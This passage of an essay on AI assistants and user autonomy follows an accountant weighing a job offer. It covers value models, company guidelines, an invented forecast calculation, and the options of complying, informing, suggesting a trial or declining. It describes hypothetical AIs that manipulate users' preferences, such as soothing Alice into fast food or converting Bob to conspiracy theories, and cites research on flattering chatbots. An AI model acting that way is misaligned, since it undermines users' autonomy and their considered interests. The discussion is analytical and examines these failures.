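The danger is that an AI would treat every conflict as a fault. Bob, an example from Tiberius, values both work and family. He lives with such a conflict and would be worse off if he gave up either. Kanwal and Tran propose that an AI's actions are acceptable as long as the total conflict stays below a set limit, but they leave open how to measure conflict and where to set the limit, and those choices would determine the outcome in most real cases.

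An assistant could also ask people for their reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that when someone ranks career above relationships, the ranking looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. Economists have tried to fix this by counting only the preferences people would have with full information, or without addictions and biases. But someone still has to decide what counts as full information or as a bias, which can't be determined from the ranking.

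Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which record what a value means to a person and how it connects to their other values. An assistant using one might find that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. It might learn that by "family" the accountant mainly means financial security, in which case her request fits her stated value after all. This is a sensible way to avoid misreading her, but the work is still mostly theoretical. An assistant would also need a way to tell when a reason is really social pressure. The accountant might say that she wants to be a good provider, which could be a value, a pressure she has absorbed from her parents, or both.

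Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think scoring options on a single scale is fine for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. But some options may be incomparable, meaning neither is better and they aren't equally good. If the accountant can't choose between the two jobs, and raising the pay of one by $500 a year wouldn't settle it, the jobs probably aren't tied.

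In such a case, a good assistant helps the person make an informed choice and stays neutral about the answer. It doesn't pretend to know which option is best or try to optimize her life, and it leaves room for her values to change without manipulating them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would train AI to meet society's standards for good assistance, which they think people should agree on collectively. This approach is attractive for a decision like hers, but people who agree that an assistant should respect autonomy may still disagree about whether it should mention the commute twice.

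### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave in *Claude's Constitution*, which asks them to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to care about their long-term well-being. When someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favor their autonomy. It should also avoid encouraging people to rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

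OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version, models should help users "make their own best decisions." They should try to understand users' goals, give critical feedback when appropriate, and avoid steering users with an agenda. OpenAI's later *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* also lists respect for users' freedom among the Spec's aims.

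Both companies leave the decision to the user, and neither treats pleasing her as enough. They differ mainly in emphasis. Anthropic asks Claude to care about long-term well-being in its own right, which gives Claude a reason to mention the commute even if the accountant hasn't asked. OpenAI's summary starts from her goals, so its models would have the clearest reason to mention the commute if she had said she wanted more time at home or expected the job to make her happier. In practice, the two approaches would probably produce similar advice.

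A company's written principles don't prove that its models follow them. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, including to rank possible responses. But Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* acknowledges that the model's outputs may not always follow it. To see whether either company has found the right balance, researchers would need to test what the models do when a user's request, values and likely satisfaction conflict.

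### Combining two forecasts

If the AI does discuss the accountant's satisfaction, it can combine her forecast with its own evidence and give more weight to whichever tends to be more accurate. All the numbers in this example are invented.

She predicts that the new job will raise her life satisfaction by 1.5 points after a year, compared with staying. People like her overestimate such gains by 0.5 points on average, so the AI corrects her forecast to +1.0. Forecasts like hers have a typical error of 2 points even after that correction. A forecast based on what happened to similar people is −0.5, with a typical error of 1 point.

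The standard method weights each forecast by the inverse of its error variance, which is the square of its typical error. Her forecast gets 1/2² = 0.25 and the other gets 1/1² = 1. The combined forecast is:

(0.25 × 1.0 + 1 × (−0.5)) / (0.25 + 1) = −0.2

The combined forecast's typical error is √(1 / 1.25), or about 0.9 points, which is smaller than that of either forecast alone. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is still about a 41% chance that the new job would leave her more satisfied, so "You will be less happy" would be a misleading summary.

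The result depends heavily on how accurate the outcome-based forecast really is:

| Typical error of outcome-based forecast | Weight on her forecast | Combined forecast | Typical error of combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | −0.41 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 20% | −0.20 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 50% | +0.25 | 1.4 |

The combined forecast favors the new job once the outcome-based error exceeds about 1.4 points. The models that Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested had a larger average error than that, though they were estimating people's present satisfaction, not the effect of a change. An AI that wrongly believed its error was below 1.4 points would advise against the new job when it should recommend it.

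The method also assumes that the errors in the two forecasts are independent. They may be correlated if, for example, she has read the same articles about commuting that the AI learned from. If her forecast has a typical error of 2, the other has a typical error of 1, and the correlation between the errors is 0.5, the best weight on her forecast falls to zero because it adds no information to the other forecast.

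None of this settles whether she should take the job. Even if the AI were certain that the job would lower her satisfaction by exactly 0.2 points, she might gladly accept that for her children's education. The AI can't learn from more satisfaction data how many points she would give up for the other things the job offers.

The AI could estimate that number from other people's choices, but then it would be applying their values to her. It could use her own past choices, but those include whatever forecasting errors she made at the time. Or it could ask her, but then it would be relying on her stated values again. She may not be able to give a number, and if duty and satisfaction are incomparable for her, one may not exist. The forecast alone won't show whether her choice is an error about outcomes or a difference in ends, but the AI can help her work that out.

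### When an AI changes what satisfies people

An AI that talks to her every day could change what satisfies her. Her later satisfaction rating would then partly measure the AI's influence, not just how well the two jobs suit her.

Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well. Suppose the assistant learned in training that soothing her worries about health leaves her more satisfied than reminding her to eat well. It lets her go back to fast food, and she ends up truly content. If we judge the assistant by her final satisfaction, it did an excellent job, but the Alice who first asked for help would be horrified.

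To analyze such cases, Carroll and colleagues model a person whose way of evaluating things changes over time, partly in response to what the AI does. In one example, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the first push, which scores −100, but afterward he enjoys the material, and each further push scores +100. The total becomes positive at the third push, so from then on an AI that adds up his reactions scores higher by converting him.

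Sticking to a person's original wishes isn't safe either. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His AI could motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet he hates it, but an AI that follows his original ambition would keep pushing him to continue.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards for such an AI and found a serious problem with each.

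| Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards changing her early so that later moments score well |
| Her final judgment | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Her initial judgment | Can trap her in old wishes or make her miserable |
| The judgments she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on them, and can still influence her in unwanted ways |
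| Hers at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Her immediate reaction | Can reward clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| One "correct" judgment | Someone has to choose it |
| Every judgment she could come to hold | Often permits only inaction |

Under the last and most cautious standard, an AI may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to have. Suppose the accountant now rates her old job 7 and the new one 6. The AI persuades her that family dinners are overrated, and she comes to rate the new job 8 and the old one 5. She later approves, but the persuasion fails because it leaves her worse off by her present values. Telling her the true driving time would be more likely to pass.

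People's possible values differ so much that almost any help might fail by one of them. As Kanwal and Tran point out, doing nothing always passes, so an AI using this standard would probably recommend it often, which would be little help to someone who has to answer an employer by Friday.

These examples are deliberately simple and prove only that each standard can fail. The trials of chatbots give some evidence of real influence. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people became less willing to repair a relationship after one conversation with a flattering AI. No trial has shown an AI changing what satisfies someone over several years. But the objection is serious even without such proof, because training an AI on users' later satisfaction would reward any influence that raised it, whether or not the users would have agreed to the influence.

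Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far and how fast an AI may shift a person's preferences, compared with what would have happened otherwise. In education, the comparison might be with a human tutor. They admit that avoiding influence is a poor goal when a person's preferences are already changing in a harmful direction, as with an addiction. Someone would then have to decide which changes are improvements, which again requires a judgment about values.

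Developers could at least get cleaner evidence by basing forecasts on people the AI hadn't advised and by not rewarding the AI for how satisfied its own users become. They could also ask people, before and after a change, what they think of the old life and the new one. If the accountant's earlier and later selves both preferred the old job, that would be much stronger evidence than a single rating of 8. If they disagreed, the AI should tell her so rather than settle the disagreement by changing her mind.

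### Comply, inform, suggest a trial or decline

The assistant could write the letter, tell her what it knows about the commute, suggest that she test the new life first, or decline to help. The table shows the conditions that favor each response.

| Response | Can she undo the choice? | Stakes | Evidence about her | Prior consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Easily, or she has already thought it through | Low, or hers to accept | Little sign of a mistake | Not needed |
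| Inform | Matters more if she can't | High enough to be worth a minute of her time | Relevant facts she may not know | Not needed |
| Suggest a trial | Not easily, but she can test it first | High | Weak, but a trial would improve it | Not needed for a suggestion |
| Decline | No, or only at great cost | Severe | Strong and specific to her | She asked the AI in advance to hold her back |

The strongest case here is for informing her. It takes her a minute to read that the drive is longer than she thinks, and that the forecast slightly favors staying but could easily be wrong. The AI should also mention what might count on the other side, such as the effect of the money on her family. If she has already considered all this, she has lost very little. Repeating the warning is harder to justify, because she learns nothing new the second time. *Position* makes the practical point that people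 will abandon an assistant that scolds them for one that doesn't.

A trial would give her evidence about herself instead of about other commuters. She could drive the route at rush hour for a week, or ask her present employer for a few months' leave. This fits Kanwal and Tran's further proposal that an AI should do more to keep a person's options open when it is less sure what she wants. But the offer may expire, and a week is too short to show whether she would get used to the traffic or tired of it. In Gilbert and Ebert's photography experiment, being able to reverse a choice also made people less satisfied with it. Still, a week of driving seems worth the trouble for a job that could take up her evenings for years.

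Declining to write the letter is much harder to defend. The invented forecast of a 0.2-point loss, with a typical error of 0.9, is far too weak to justify obstructing a legal decision about her own career. She can write the letter herself, which may limit the harm of a refusal, but the harm would be greater if she relied on the AI for her correspondence, and greater still if every available assistant refused for the same reason. Requests to harm other people are different, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant might refuse those. The accountant's children also have an interest in her choice, but parents make such decisions all the time, and an AI has no special standing to represent the children against her.

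Prior consent could change the answer. Suppose she told the AI last month, "If I ever try to accept a job that gets me home after seven, make me wait a week." She foresaw this situation and chose a safeguard against her own excitement, so delaying the letter for a week would respect her authority. The AI should remind her of the instruction and ask whether anything has changed. If she has since learned that her husband is losing his job, the instruction may no longer fit, and she should be able to cancel it. If nothing has changed except that the recruiter has phoned again, the AI has good reason to make her wait. If she still wants the job after a week, it should write the letter.
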